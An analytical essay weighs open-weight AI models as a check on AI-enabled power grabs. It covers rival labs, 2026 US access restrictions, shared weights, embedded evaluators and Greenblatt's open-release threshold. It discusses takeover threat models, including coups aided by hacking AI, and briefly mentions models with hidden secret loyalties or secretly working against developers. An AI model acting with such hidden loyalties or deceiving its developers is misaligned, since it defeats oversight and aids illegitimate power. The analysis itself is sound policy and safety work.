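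Davidson told 80,000 Hours that worries about power grabs favour moving from one project to two or three, but "don't really push towards moving to 10 or open sourcing superhuman AI". He still thinks developers should release a model openly by default if they are very confident that it can't cause an irreversible catastrophe, and that safety research might have benefited greatly if GPT-4 had been open from the start.

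A calculation shows why he might stop at three. Suppose the head of a laboratory is plotting to take power, and each rival laboratory has an independent 70% chance of exposing the plot. With one rival, the plot has a 30% chance of staying secret. A second rival reduces this to 9% and a third to about 3%. More rivals would add very little protection, but each could misuse its AI or let someone steal it.

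Even a second developer may add risk. One participant in an online discussion of Forethought's report guessed that putting everyone in a single project would make a takeover by people more likely but a takeover by AI with its own goals less likely. Rivals may rush, which would leave them less time to check that their AI does what it should.

### What happened when one government restricted two laboratories

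The calculation assumes that rivals fail independently, but in June 2026 the United States government restricted the newest models of two competing laboratories within two weeks.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and the order didn't explain the security concern in any detail. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

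Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations got access. On the day OpenAI announced the model, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies.

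For a few days at the end of June, anyone who wanted the newest model from either company therefore needed the government's approval. OpenAI said it didn't want this to become a long-term arrangement (The National, 2026). Anthropic had restored Fable 5 by 1 July, after a two-week standoff with the government (Bove, 2026). A week later, the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a public launch on 9 July, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that officials and companies were still negotiating access case by case.

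The government cited security and relaxed most of the restrictions within a month, so this wasn't a power grab. Open models made little difference. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order to Anthropic, but Anthropic's older models were still available, and one of them, Opus 4.8, did better than GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests. Still, the episode shows how quickly a government can act against two rivals. A president who wanted to deprive his opponents of good AI could use the same powers, give the same reasons, and restrict the older models too.

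In the example of the plot, suppose there are two rivals and a 20% chance that the government silences both. The plot then stays secret 27% of the time instead of 9%. Adding a third rival under the same government lowers this only to 22%. Adding people with open models instead lowers it to 19%, if the government can't silence them and they have a 30% chance of exposing the plot.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a weak check can add more than another strong one if it doesn't fail when the others do. This is the best reply to Davidson. But people with open models would need at least a 19% chance of exposing the plot to be more useful than the third rival, and a ban might frighten most of them into silence. An equally strong closed laboratory in another country would be better still, but the best closed models are currently American.

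### Giving courts and parties the leader's best model

Davidson would also give selected people access to dangerous capabilities. For an AI that is very good at political strategy, he suggests giving access to a hundred of the laboratory's employees, a hundred members of each party in Congress, and people in the executive, the intelligence services and the judiciary. This could keep any faction from outmanoeuvring the others, and the laboratory would not have to release the AI to the public.

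Forethought would decide who gets each kind of AI based on the danger it poses. It would share strategic AI widely, and give hacking AI first to the people who protect critical systems. It would give AI that does AI research to employees and auditors, so that nobody could give an AI a secret loyalty that others can't detect. Few people would have AI that designs weapons, and several government bodies would oversee it. In each case, Forethought mainly wants to prevent one person or group from having the capability alone.

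Access to the leader's model is much better than an open model where both sides compete on strategy, because it gives the opposition the same AI as the president. But it works only while the leader or the government allows it. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the day the order arrived, and a parliament using the leader's model through the leader's service could lose it just as fast.

An opposition party would also have to trust the service. Forethought wants several independent groups to keep and review records of how people use powerful AI, which would help expose a plotter. But if the leader controlled those records, he could use them to read his opponents' plans. A secretly loyal model could also give his opponents bad advice. A party that runs an open model on its own computers can keep its questions private, but it can't be sure the model isn't secretly loyal to someone else.

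The leader may never offer access. Anthropic decided which companies could use Mythos Preview to repair their software, and it seems to have chosen reasonably. But Konwinski objects to this kind of dependence in general because "good intentions are not a governance system". Wiblin answers that legislatures, courts and armies are powerful enough today to insist on access, if they do so early.

A good open model could help institutions that check the leader negotiate for access to its AI. A court that can do most of its work without the leader's AI has less reason to accept poor terms, such as letting the leader read its questions. If the leader cuts off the court's access, the court can use a model that is several months behind instead of losing AI altogether.

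### Keeping copies in several countries

If several countries build AI together, Davidson wants each to keep its own copy of the weights, so that the United States couldn't seize the only copy and shut out its partners. Of the four alternatives, this is the most like an open model, because each country could keep running its copy without anyone's permission, though that copy would start with no lag.

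The former partners would start to fall behind as soon as the partnership broke down. If a government seized the project and continued the research alone, then a year later its former partners would have a model a year behind, unless they could train a better one. Open models that stayed six months behind would by then be the better choice. Shared weights are therefore most useful in the first months of a crisis, and a steady supply of open models is more useful later.

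Shared weights would also mainly protect foreign governments, which could use their copies to resist pressure from Washington. Those governments could misuse the AI themselves, and they might not let an American opposition party use their copies, whereas the party could use an open model directly.

Davidson welcomed Britain's plan to build its own computing clusters as an insurance policy against a power grab in the United States. Wiblin replied that Britain would still be much weaker, so the plan might protect it only if defence is fairly easy. Davidson also saw hope in the global chip supply chain, a check that has little to do with who has the best model. Advanced chipmakers depend on suppliers around the world, so an American government that tried to dominate everyone else could slow its own growth for a long time.

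### Putting evaluators inside the laboratory

Outside evaluators can tell the leader's opponents what AI the leader has, although they don't give those opponents better AI. This would help with two problems that open models can't solve: a laboratory may use a model for months before anyone else knows about it, and defenders may discover a plot too late.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, almost the same access as its own risk assessment staff. The researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and can ask employees about their work. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its conclusions. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.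 Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

OpenAI's arrangement is weaker. On 16 November, it signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

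Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, but if the head of the laboratory used an AI to seize power, the AI would be doing what he intended. METR's task at Anthropic is broader and includes the company's own practices, so METR has a better chance of noticing misuse by executives. However, Anthropic doesn't share details of its models' architecture, whereas Forethought thinks auditors should ideally get the training code, the data and the full history of changes to the code, because a secret loyalty could be hidden anywhere in them.

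Both arrangements are voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have a lot of control over what outsiders see and publish. Anthropic directly pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and already has a joint business with it. A group of evaluators has objected to this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

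A laboratory planning something illegal could end its arrangement with outside evaluators. But if Anthropic suddenly sent METR's researchers home, they could tell the public, as long as they remained free to talk. That might be a useful warning, and people with open models could then begin preparing earlier.

### How open models could help other people seize power

People other than the leader might also want to seize power. Army officers, criminal groups and foreign intelligence services can use open models too, and these models could make a coup possible for people who would otherwise lack the skills.

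Hacking is the clearest example. Someone plotting a coup doesn't need to defeat the whole state if he can disrupt the right systems at the right moment. An officer with a few hundred soldiers might want to shut down the capital's phone network for one night so that commanders loyal to the government can't speak to each other. He would once have needed a team of skilled hackers, any of whom could have reported him. A model like Mythos Preview could reduce the number of people he needs, and once an open model can do the same work, he won't need an AI lab's permission either.

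A model that is good enough for the task, even if it trails the frontier, therefore helps attackers as well as defenders. If the phone company hasn't repaired its software, the officer's model only has to be good enough to break in, even though the government has a better one.

Open models could also help other groups seize power, and that risk could outweigh the benefit of checking the leader. Suppose the leader has a 10% chance of seizing power and open models reduce it to 7%. If they also give ten other groups a 0.5% chance each, the chance that someone seizes power rises from 10% to about 11.5%.

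Strikes and protests might still remove an officer who took power in an ordinary coup, while a leader with loyal AI might stay in power permanently. A slightly higher risk of ordinary coups could be worth accepting if it lowered the risk of a permanent one, but nobody knows how large either effect is.

### Greenblatt's threshold for open release

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, considers a different danger in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released* (2025). He estimates that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of the estimate comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people. An added chance of about one in 300 each year would be enough to produce that average.

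Greenblatt nevertheless thinks releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. He puts the chance of AI taking over from humans at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could save more lives than the releases would take. Open models help outsiders do safety research and let people see what AI can do. He mentions that this awareness would also make it harder to use AI in a coup. But he calls the harm "a large tax in blood" and won't campaign for these releases.

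Greenblatt's argument offers only modest support for open models as a check on the leader, because the benefit he describes comes mostly from research and public awareness, not from people using open models to resist anyone. He says this benefit would be much smaller if laboratories gave safety researchers better access to closed models, as Anthropic has since done for METR. One commenter thought he had overestimated the benefit to research even in 2025, because safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. Greenblatt agreed that this was quite uncertain.

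Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful once models can make algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. The AI in Forethought's coup scenarios, which is better than the best human experts, would be well past that point. If developers followed Greenblatt's judgement, they would stop openly releasing better models before the leader became most dangerous. He thinks most large companies and governments would probably stop by then anyway.

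### When a lag protects people

A lag between closed and open models can help protect against the officer with a few hundred soldiers. If closed models can find the flaws in a phone network seven months before open models can, and the phone company needs three months to find and repair them, it finishes four months before the officer gets a good enough model. If the lag were only two months, he would have a month to attack. Forethought's plan to give hacking AI to defenders before others would deliberately create a similar delay.

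This works only if the leader helps the phone company instead of keeping the flaws secret for his own use. A longer lag is better if the leader is honest and others are dangerous, but a shorter one is better if the leader is the danger, so nobody can choose the right lag in advance without knowing which is the case.

The lag also changes with the leader's speed. If the leading laboratories slow down for safety reasons and open developers don't, open models catch up and defenders get less time to prepare. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticises the AI 2027 forecast for ignoring this. Even the version in which the leaders slow down omits what people do with open models. The paper also raises the question of what foreign armies would do with models a year behind the frontier if they feared a permanent loss of power. They might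 restrain the leader, but might also start a war.

A few months can be enough to repair software, but not to prepare for a new disease. Greenblatt recommends much better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could stop people from buying the material for a dangerous virus, but that screening isn't in place. He therefore thinks developers of open models should at least leave virology out of the training data. This would hardly weaken open models as a check on the leader, because a judge or journalist doesn't need to know how to make a virus. Leaving out hacking skills would weaken that check much more, because defenders need them too.
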